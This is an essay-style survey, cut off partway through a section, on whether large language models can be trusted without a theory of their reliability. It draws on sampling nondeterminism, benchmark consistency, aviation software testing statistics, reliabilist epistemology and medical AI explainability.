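# Whether large language models can be trusted without a theory of their reliability

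## What reliability, trust and a theory of reliability mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, after which it can answer questions, translate, summarise, write computer code and, when connected to other software, take actions such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. A deployer is a person or organisation that puts such a model to use and is responsible for the results. Air Canada was the deployer in a case that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. A customer read on the airline's chatbot that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy ruled this out. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages.

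A deployer can test a model before release and count how often it fails, but there is not yet an accepted account of when it will fail next, on which inputs, and why. People disagree about how much this matters for trust, partly because they mean different things by "reliable", "trust" and "theory".

### How a model produces an answer, and how people test it

A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

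Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service system with four possible next tokens and raw scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where z is the score and T is the temperature, a setting that the deployer can often choose. At T = 1 the four probabilities come to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the favourite to 87%, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 45%. A decoder that always takes the top token will look up the order every time. A decoder that samples, drawing at random with these probabilities, will deny the request about once in fifty runs at T = 1. Because the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, one different draw can change everything after it. In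 an agent (a system in which the model takes actions through software tools), the difference may be a refund that one customer gets and another doesn't.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means taking the top token, often doesn't end the variation. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The completions differ because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens nearly tie, those digits determine which one the model picks. *How Much Determinism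 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (late 2026) still treats this as a problem for anyone who assumes that a prompt and a decoding rule fix the output.

People usually test models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Marking is easy when the answer is one letter, as in the multiple-choice tests in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), but harder when the task is a simulated conversation with an airline customer. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24. Developers most often report accuracy, the share of tasks the model got right, frequently from a single run.

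### Failure, reliability and trust

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement for the task. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning that led to it was invalid, and count it as a success when a system detects that its own reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. Rabanser and colleagues give an example from customer service. An agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check, and the caller happens to be the real account holder. This is a failure if the deployer's rules require the check, even though nobody is harmed, and a benchmark that marks only the final booking will miss it.

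Reliability is the probability that a system performs a stated function without failure, over a stated number of uses, under stated conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a similar definition from an international standard, but with a period of time instead of a number of uses. The number of uses matters because a model that succeeds on 99% of single uses has only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred without a failure, if its failures are independent.

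The stated conditions, or operating conditions, are the users, inputs, tools and circumstances that a reliability claim covers. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use differ from the inputs in the test. It can be as minor as a change in a flight database's date format from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025".

Some models also attach a confidence score to their answers, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is the ability of the score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary coding agent that flags bugs. A team blocks every code change that the agent flags with more than 85% confidence, but a month later finds that the agent is poorly calibrated, because flags at 90% were right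 only 55% of the time. Suppose the developers then rescale the scores to match the agent's accuracy on average, but nearly every flag ends up at about 70%. The scores are now well calibrated, but the team still cannot tell which flags to believe because the scores no longer separate real bugs from false alarms.

Reliance is acting on a model's output, and trust is the attitude that makes someone willing to do so without checking. An editor who uses a model's summary after comparing every line with the original relies on the model without trusting it. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues distinguish trust, which belongs to the user, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the model, so a user can trust a model that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is. They worry that fluent, easy conversation increases trust whether or not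 the model deserves it. Opacity, which means that users cannot inspect or follow the steps that produced an output, then makes it hard for them to notice the mismatch. The dispute is therefore about when trust is warranted, and the fact that people do trust these systems does not settle it.

### Three kinds of account

A deployer who asks for an account of a model's failures might want any of three things.

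- A statistical account gives how often the model fails: say, 20% of the time on refund requests.
- A predictive account gives which inputs it will fail on. Its most demanding form is instance-level prediction, a forecast for one particular input as opposed to an average over many.
- A mechanistic account gives why it fails, in terms of how the model was trained or what happens inside it when it runs.

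Any of these can count as a theory of reliability if it predicts when or how often a system fails, or explains why, beyond the cases already tested, and if evidence could show it wrong. There may be other requirements. A table of past test results does not qualify because it covers only the cases already tested.

The explanation of why outputs vary at temperature zero is a small, successful piece of mechanistic work. If the order of addition caused the variation, fixing that order should have made every completion identical, and a single different one would have counted against the explanation. Thinking Machines fixed the order and got 1,000 identical completions. However, the explanation does not predict which outputs are false, and a model with perfectly repeatable arithmetic can still repeat the same mistake.

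### Two models with the same score

Two models can both succeed on 80% of attempts at a benchmark of 100 tasks but fail in different ways. Model A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Model B has an 80% chance of solving any given task each time it tries.

One run of the benchmark can't distinguish model A from model B. A scores exactly 80, and B scores near 80, usually between roughly 72 and 88 because of chance. The lists of failed tasks don't help either, because each contains about twenty tasks. A second run does distinguish the models, because A fails the same twenty tasks again, while B fails a new set of about twenty that includes only about four from its first list.

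Five runs make the contrast plainer. The figures for B assume that its attempts are independent of one another.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80 | about 33 |
| Tasks failed in all five runs | 20 | almost certainly none |
| Failures per run after a person takes over 20 tasks | 0 | about 16 |
| Accuracy if the majority of five runs decides | 80% | about 94% |
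| Outcome consistency, over many runs | 1 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency, in the last row, is one of twelve reliability metrics from Rabanser and colleagues. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0.

With A, the deployer can send the twenty bad tasks to a person, block them, or ask engineers what they have in common. The other eighty then run without failures. None of this works with B, because it fails one time in five on every task. Whichever twenty tasks the deployer hands over, the other eighty still fail at that rate. Confidence scores that depend only on the task don't help either. A score of 80% on every task would be perfectly calibrated for B, but it wouldn't help the deployer choose which tasks to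 hand over.

B has one advantage over A, which is that repetition helps it, as the majority vote shows. Repetition doesn't help A because it gives the same wrong answer every time. But voting requires answers that software can compare and failures that are independent. It also suits questions better than actions, because repeating an action such as issuing a refund repeats its effects.

A benchmark score can vary with the choice of test items, or because the model behaves differently from run to run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing, urges evaluators to report the run-to-run variation for each task, since only that shows whether failures are systematic or random.

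A's failures are fixed, but the deployer may still be unable to recognise them in advance. The deployer knows the twenty bad tasks only because the benchmark contained them. When task 101 arrives, somebody has to decide whether it belongs with the eighty or with the twenty. That is a choice of reference class, the group of cases whose success rate the deployer takes as the rate for the case at hand. If all twenty failures involve currency conversion, the choice may be easy. If they have nothing visible in common, the deployer of A can only estimate an 80% chance of success on each new task, and is no better placed than the deployer of B.

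### What is missing

We can measure a large language model's average performance on tests, but there is no accepted theory for using those averages to predict its performance on untested inputs, its rare failures, or the performance of its next version.

Untested inputs pose the same problem as task 101, on a much larger scale. Classical reliability engineering starts from a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are currently ill-defined for LLM agents. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list, so there is no fixed pattern of demands over which to average a failure rate.

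Tail risk is the risk from failures so rare that a test set will probably contain none. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of not appearing in a 100-task test, but a service with a million uses should expect about a hundred of them.

Pan and colleagues treat a reliability result as valid only for the exact configuration that the testers ran. After a change to the model, the prompt or the tools, the deployer has to retest whatever the change affects. A new model might solve all of A's twenty bad tasks but fail on five that used to be safe, and the deployer couldn't predict this from the old average.

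Researchers disagree about how deep the gap goes. Pan and colleagues think that the established methods of reliability engineering remain a usable foundation, provided that engineers rethink what counts as a stress, a repair or a use. Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious about carrying over the classical definition. They propose measuring behaviour now while the formal theory develops, and note that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar, Saparov and colleagues already listed as problems the lack of a rigorous conception of what models can do and the limits of benchmarks for assuring safety.

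There are four main views on whether trusting a model requires a theory of its reliability. The first is that it does, because past successes alone give no reason to expect success on a different case. The second is that a track record is enough if it is long and comes from conditions like those in which the deployer will use the model. On the third view, trust rests on the reviewers, tests and permissions that catch a model's failures or limit the damage. Some researchers hold a fourth view, that parts of a theory already exist in statistics, in methods for predicting failures, and in work on training and internal mechanisms.

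## The case that trust needs a theory

A deployer tests a language model on some inputs and then uses it on others. Good test results are a reason to expect good results in use only if something connects the two, and people who think trust needs a theory argue that a theory would provide that connection. Safety engineers made a version of this argument in the early 1990s, when they asked how much testing it would take to show that an aircraft's software was safe. Philosophers have arrived at a related argument by asking what would justify believing a chatbot's output.

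### How much a clean run of tests shows

The engineers' argument begins with a short calculation. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the worst failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

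p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. After n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

A deployer can often run 3,000 tests in a day, but the same approach is impractical for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Applied to hours instead of tests, the formula requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets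 it still has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and the system being tested is probably one of many on each aircraft.

The table sets this beside two of their other examples, all as they stood in 1993. The last column applies the 3/n formula.

| Requirement | Failure rate | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear industry: the best figure that a safety analysis may assume for safety-critical software | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
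| Civil airliners: catastrophic failure conditions | 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years |
| Urban trains: a safety-critical processor | 1 in a trillion hours | 340 million years |

Even with many copies of a system running at once, a rare failure can take too long to observe. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

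The 3/n bound tells a deployer how bad the system could still be. A deployer may be more interested in how likely the clean run is to continue, and Littlewood and Strigini answer that with Bayes' rule, which combines the test results with a prior (what the observer believed before testing). Take a uniform prior, on which every success rate s between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are clean too is

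∫₀¹ sⁿ⁺ᵐ ds ÷ ∫₀¹ sⁿ ds = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this comes to (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over a half. After 1,000 clean trials, the next trial has a 99.9% chance of success, but the chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is only about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini use a uniform prior over failure rates and get the same result for hours of operation.

They admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. So they also asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand for a modest test to be convincing. In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has run for a thousand in testing. With one prior that gives the required answer, the observer already put the chance at 46% before the test, so the thousand hours raised it by four points. Some priors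 of the same mathematical form are more pessimistic, including one that goes from 25% to 50%, but 25% is still a lot of confidence to have in an untested system.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is confident of very high reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have had most of that confidence before the testing began. They add that this earlier belief needs a scientific foundation. A theory of reliability could provide one.

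### What a theory would add

Other kinds of engineering have such foundations. If an accepted theory implies that a beam which holds ten tonnes will hold anything lighter, one test at ten tonnes covers every lighter load. The inference works because the engineer knows which quantity stresses the beam and that the beam's behaviour changes smoothly with it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally lacks both such a quantity and smooth behaviour. Its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program may handle one input correctly and fail on a very similar one.

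They add that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment places on software. For language models this is the problem of distribution shift, and it affects even deployers with modest requirements. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests covering the kinds of request that make up 90% of use, and no test resembles the remaining 10%. The tests bound the failure rate on the familiar requests at about 0.1%. But the model could fail on all the others, so the deployer can only guarantee an overall failure rate of at most about 10%. Another 30,000 tests of the familiar kind would barely change that figure. A theory that linked performance on the two kinds of request could lower it without more tests.

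Engineers tried several ways to manage without a theory of reliability. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. But the faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up early, and the rest are rarely triggered and slow to find. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend line for one experimental program until it met the aviation requirement. Testers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. Researchers also extrapolate to forecast rare language-model failures, though by other methods.

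Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and researchers ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Majority voting among runs of a language model has the same weakness, and using several different models may not fix it if their developers trained them on much the same text.

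A developer's history is also weak evidence. If a company's last n products all met a requirement, and we start from prior ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of meeting it. For five products, that is 6/7, or about 86%. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists.

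### Believing an opaque source

In epistemology, reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Most people cannot explain how their eyes work, but on this view they still know that there is a cup in front of them. Internalists hold instead that the believer must have access to the reasons that support the belief.

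Susan Schneider, in *Chatbot Epistemology* (2025), argues that chatbots fail both standards. They fail the reliabilist standard because they fabricate answers and behave erratically. To meet the internalist standard, a user would need to know how the system generated an output, where its reasons came from, how to trace an error, and that nobody had tampered with the system. Users could in principle leave this to experts, as they do in medicine, but outside experts often have no access to the model, and inside experts understand only fragments of it. Schneider cites a study in which Anthropic's researchers traced how a small model did a simple sum and found that the steps it used differed from the ones it described when asked.

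The reliabilist half of this argument depends on error rates, and Schneider was writing mainly about models available in August 2024. A better model on a narrower task might be reliable enough. The internalist half risks ruling out too much, since few drivers could explain how a satellite navigation system finds a route, although experts can. Schneider's most durable point is that each new version of a system needs further study, even if the name stays the same, because evidence that the previous version was reliable, or that experts understood it, does not automatically carry over. She calls this the challenge of diachronic justification, and it applies however low the previous version's error rate was.

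Magnus writes in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that even if he knew all the details of a chatbot's algorithm and training data, he could not form "a sensible expectation" of how likely its output is to be true. He therefore rejects the idea, which Schneider's internalist argument might suggest, that the problem is secrecy and that publishing everything about a model would solve it. If he is right, opacity and the lack of a theory are separate problems. Users of a fully published model could still have no idea when it will fail, and a rule that predicted failures from the topic and wording of a question would help users even if they could see nothing inside the model.

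Magnus also explains why a good record is hard to interpret. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, the user cannot tell whether its developer improved it in general or patched only that answer.

The comparison with eyesight now looks less favourable to the chatbot. People can't inspect their own visual system, but they know that it does badly in the dark and at a distance. Peter Denning's opinion piece, Communications of the ACM's *In Large Language Models We Trust?* (2025), describes the engineering equivalent, a "safe operating range". Chip makers raise the clock speed, record how often errors occur, and warn customers not to run the chip any faster. According to Denning, researchers have been unable to define such a range for language models, and he doubts that any restriction on prompts would guarantee answers free of fabrication. (He also puts the lowest hallucination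 rate in early experiments at about 15%, but he gives no source, and his case doesn't need the number.)

Denning contrasts language models with neural networks that learn continuous, bounded functions, where a small change in the input makes only a small change in the correct output. He argues that a mathematical theorem limits the error of such networks even on inputs not seen in training. This overstates the theorem, which shows that a sufficiently accurate network exists but not that training will find it. Still, like Littlewood and Strigini, he identifies continuity as the missing property. Adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer, so success on one wording is a poor guide to success on similar wordings.

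In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) examines trust between people. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they trust colleagues who can answer for their work. They can also rely on an instrument, as long as somebody understands it and takes responsibility for it. Many AI systems do not meet this condition, because their calculations are too fast and complex for anyone, including their developers, to follow in full. Koskinen calls reliance on them "blind". One of her examples is a small printed patch that researchers designed to make image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. The patch worked, but it is not entirely clear why.

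Her conclusion is narrower than Schneider's. She argues that philosophers have no satisfactory account of trust in science that relies on such systems, but she does not claim that scientists who use them have no justification for their results. Her opponents include computational reliabilists, who think that scientists may rely on an opaque process if it consistently gives reliable results. Her point also applies to deployers. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal readily held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer, but that did not mean anyone at the airline could have predicted it.

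### Where the argument is weakest

Most uses of a language model don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli claim that testing is infeasible for failure rates below about one in ten million hours, and they count anything worse than one in 1,000 hours as low reliability. A company that can tolerate one bad meeting summary in 200 needs about 600 tests without a failure to show that it meets that requirement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

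Butler and Finelli also found an exception to their result. Their figure of 1.14 million years applies to a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the expected wait for a first failure drops to 1.32 years. Many language-model deployments are closer to the second case, since software can send a model thousands of requests in parallel. Marking the answers is harder, because someone has to decide whether each reply about a refund broke the company's policy. Butler and Finelli warned that this kind of checking can take much longer than running the test.

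The figure of 340,000 years is therefore irrelevant to ordinary deployments. But the unfamiliar 10% of requests still matter, as do rare failures in a service with millions of uses or in an agent whose actions nobody can undo. The argument from engineering is strong in these cases, but weak for a meeting summary that a colleague will read anyway.

Aviation raises a harder objection, because regulators certify flight software without measuring its failure rate or having a theory of when it will fail. The certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets out good development practice and documentation. It omits numerical requirements for software errors because its drafters concluded that no existing method could estimate the probability of such errors with enough confidence. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft computing, records that the British Civil Aviation Authority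 certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that the authority could not establish its view of the software "to a fully verifiable level". Passengers still board these aircraft, and few people would call them unreasonable.

IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial electronics, recommends statistical testing. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

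Defenders of the theory view can reply that flight software engineers start from a written specification of what the program must do, and can trace each requirement to a piece of the design and inspect it. They can also keep safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts, and change a trusted design a little at a time. These practices give reviewers reasons, beyond the test results, to expect correct behaviour on untested inputs, although they don't predict failures. A language model, by contrast, has no complete specification of the correct answer to every question a customer might ask. Training sets its internal numbers, so a reviewer cannot find a passage that matches the rule against late bereavement discounts. A new round of training can also change behaviour anywhere, so engineers cannot make small, contained changes to a trusted design.

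I think this reply refutes the claim that language models could earn trust the way flight software did, but it does not show that trust needs a theory.

Littlewood and Strigini thought that good practice fell far short of the assurance that the aviation requirement demands, and that only a very long period of use could show whether a system had met it. Some products have passed that test. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, were reportedly down for only three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. In aviation, then, trust came first from a disciplined process and later from a service record, and a theory of failures played little part in either.

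Some regulators now ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer can choose the methods but must show that they support the claim. As of September 2026, OpenAI asks for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce its most capable models.

A safety case still has to give reasons to expect that test results will carry over to use. An airline that cited 3,000 tests of its refund chatbot without an error would also have to argue that next month's customers will ask similar questions, and that the model will treat similar questions alike. The second claim is hard to support without a theory. The airline could instead argue that the chatbot cannot issue a refund without a clerk's approval, but the case would then depend on the clerk to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

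## The case that a track record is enough

Most people who rely on doctors and pocket calculators have no theory of when either will be wrong. They rely on them because both have usually been right. Reliabilists think a good track record can be enough, and some philosophers have extended this view to software that nobody can fully follow. If they are right, a deployer who can show that a language model usually answers correctly does not have to explain when or why it fails.

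### Reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed the best-known version of reliabilism in the 1970s. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) restates it as the rule that a reliable process justifies the beliefs it produces, whatever the believer knows about the process.

Goldman used an espresso machine to explain why the process matters as well as the result. Suppose a reliable machine and an unreliable one each make a good cup today, the second by luck. The cups taste the same, but the owner of the reliable machine has a better chance of a good cup tomorrow, as long as she still has the same machine.

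"Reliable" can mean that a process has mostly succeeded so far, or that it would mostly succeed across the cases that might come up. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, prefers the second meaning and adds that reliability is not merely a matter of track record. On this view, a record is evidence of a tendency, much as a long run of heads is evidence that a coin is biased, and the tendency rather than the record justifies the next belief.

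Goldman's rule does little to help a deployer choose a model. It implies that users of a reliable model have justified beliefs even if nobody knows the model is reliable, but the deployer needs to find out whether it is. Durán and Formanek therefore add the requirement that anyone who calls a process reliable must give reasons. Those reasons depend on further methods, such as a testing procedure, which must be reliable too. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

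### Evidence that software is reliable

Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. They wrote it for scientific simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check, and they listed four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
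- agreement between models that work in different ways
- a history of methods that have succeeded or failed
- expert knowledge.

For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher. One simulation tracked individuals, and the other tracked populations linked by travel. Because they worked differently, their agreement is less likely to be due to a quirk in how either one was built.

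Durán later extended the view to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". His examples come from science and medicine, but a hospital could also use these types to assess a language model for answering staff questions about medicines.

Technical performance covers error rates, data handling and how well a system works when conditions change. The hospital would measure how often the model answers new questions correctly, and whether its answer changes when a nurse rewords the question. Past failures are relevant too. Durán mentions the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because its makers had not tested the software thoroughly.

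Durán's second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how well the system draws on established knowledge of its subject. The hospital would ask whether pharmacists chose the reference works the model uses, and whether "correct dose" means the same in the test as on the ward.

Durán uses the term "social construction of reliability" for debate, replication and criticism by experts in the field. Other hospitals might repeat the test and publish the errors they find. In Durán's example, researchers used BenevolentAI's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other doctors warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on when the recommendation applied.

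Durán does not think a high score is enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to label people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 ID photographs. It scored 0.954, which Durán treats as getting about 95% of the faces right. (Strictly, the score is the chance that the network ranks a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because its categories had no connection to what researchers know about crime, such as how laws and social conditions determine who counts as a criminal.

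This verdict is hard to reconcile with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time, because a network that labelled 95% of people correctly would meet it. Durán could reply that the score would drop on a larger and more varied set of faces, a doubt he raises in a footnote. But the reason to expect a drop comes from what people know about crime and faces. So computational reliabilism, at least in Durán's version, needs some theory of the subject matter, but not a theory of how the software fails.

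### Drugs and doctors

Medicine has long relied on things that work for unknown reasons. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus or trend towards one. The author most often cited against requiring explainability was Alex John London, who made his case in 2019.

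London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked and still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs helped patients was a good reason to use them. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, treats this argument as the best objection to its position.

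London also argues that results from rigorous trials are often more dependable than the theories meant to explain them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, for example, because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was wrong.

These cases are good evidence that trust doesn't require knowing the mechanism. They don't show that a count of successes is enough, because a drug trial provides more than a count. Random assignment separates the drug's effect from other causes of recovery, and the entry criteria define the kind of patient studied. A trial therefore supports a statistical theory of the drug's reliability, which extends to similar patients and which later trials can contradict. Aspirin had such a theory long before researchers knew how the drug worked.

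London makes a similar comparison with human experts. An experienced doctor relies on associations that she may be unable to explain, and an equally qualified colleague may reach a different conclusion from the same facts. *Lost in digitalization* gives the name "proof is in the pudding" to the general argument that the opacity of AI does not differ fundamentally from opacity that medicine already accepts. A model is also easier to test than a doctor, because a hospital can put 1,000 questions to it in an afternoon and mark the answers, which few consultants would agree to.

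However, we know more about a doctor than her record. A doctor who can manage a complicated infection can almost certainly convert grams to milligrams, and she usually knows when to call a specialist. These expectations form a rough theory of human error, based on long experience with other people, and they may not apply to software. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites evidence that humans and AI models often make different kinds of errors. A model that correctly answers a question about a complicated infection may still get the conversion wrong.

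### Passing on what others know

People get most of their knowledge from others. A commuter crosses a bridge without checking the engineers' calculations, and a student accepts most of what a textbook contains. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that language models can likewise serve as "reliable transmission mechanisms" for knowledge that people have already justified. On this view, a model can tell a nurse the standard dose of a drug without understanding pharmacology, as long as it accurately passes on the dose that pharmacologists have established.

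Hila considers reliability necessary but not sufficient. Someone in the chain must still understand the reasons, and professionals have a duty to apply that standard in their own field. If pharmacists also left their reasoning to the model, fewer people could notice a wrong dose. Users should keep evaluating the sources they depend on.

The comparison with a textbook works best when the model repeats something that an expert has written down. A printed drug guide lists the same dose for every reader, and a correction reaches everyone who buys the next edition. A model composes each answer anew, so it might combine the adult dose of one drug with the instructions for another. The nurse benefits from the pharmacologists' work only if the model reproduces it correctly each time she asks. And if she asks how three drugs will interact in a patient with a rare disease, there may be no established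 answer for the model to repeat.

### Which record counts?

Suppose that the hospital marks 1,000 of the model's answers to medical questions and finds that 970 are right. Fifty of the questions were about children's doses, and the model got only 35 of those right. If a nurse then asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a four-year-old, the model's 70% record on children's doses is a better guide to whether its answer is right than its 97% record overall.

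The 70% rate seems the better guide to whether to believe the next answer, because the questions behind it are more like the nurse's. But the same reasoning supports dividing the questions again. Suppose 40 of the questions about children's doses gave the child's weight and 10 did not. The last column of the table shows the range of true success rates that would fit each result (the 95% Wilson interval).

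| Group of questions | Right answers | Success rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical questions | 970 of 1,000 | 97% | 96–98% |
| All except children's doses | 935 of 950 | 98.4% | 97–99% |
| Children's doses | 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |
| Children's doses, weight given | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 68–91% |
| Children's doses, weight missing | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |

If the nurse left out the weight, the most relevant rate is 20%, but it comes from only ten answers, so the true rate could be above 50%. Each division makes the group more like her case but leaves less data. Eventually the group contains only her exact question, which the hospital has never tested.

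This is the reference-class problem. A close relative, which epistemologists call the generality problem, is a serious difficulty for reliabilism. Goldman's rule requires a reliable process, but the nurse has used several at once: asking the model a question, asking it a medical question, and asking it about a child's dose. Each has its own success rate, and the rule doesn't determine which one to use. Durán and Formanek write that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a "similar situation", other things being equal, but they don't say what makes two situations similar.

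Durán's phrase "most of the time" is a smaller problem. An accuracy of 70% satisfies it, so, taken literally, his definition would justify the nurse in believing the answer about the four-year-old. Ferrario and colleagues instead ask for results that are adequate by the field's standards, including its standards for acceptable errors, which 70% would not meet because no hospital would accept three wrong doses in ten.

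Somebody also had to know to measure the error rate on children's doses separately. A pharmacist might have separated them before the test, because these doses often depend on weight and a misplaced decimal point can be fatal. Or an analyst might have noticed the pattern afterwards, while sorting the wrong answers. Patterns found this way can be due to chance. If the model had the same 3% error rate on everything, about six in every hundred arbitrary groups of 50 questions would still contain four or more errors. Fifteen errors in 50 is far too many for chance, so this pattern is real, but an analyst who found a group with four errors should hesitate to draw the same conclusion.

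Anyone who separates the two groups is predicting that the model will also do badly on future questions about children's doses. This prediction goes beyond the tested cases, and new tests could show it to be wrong, so it is already a small theory of the model's reliability. It involves no mechanism, and a reliabilist can accept it. But to get it from the total of 970, someone had to judge which questions belong together.

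The 97% also depends on the mix of questions. On a children's ward where half the questions were about doses for children, the same model would get about 84% right.

Acting on a record can also change the conditions that produced it. Durán discusses a program that correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. Their risk was low because hospitals gave them more intensive care. If a hospital sent these patients home because of the prediction, it would remove the care that had made the prediction true.

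### Updates and missing labels

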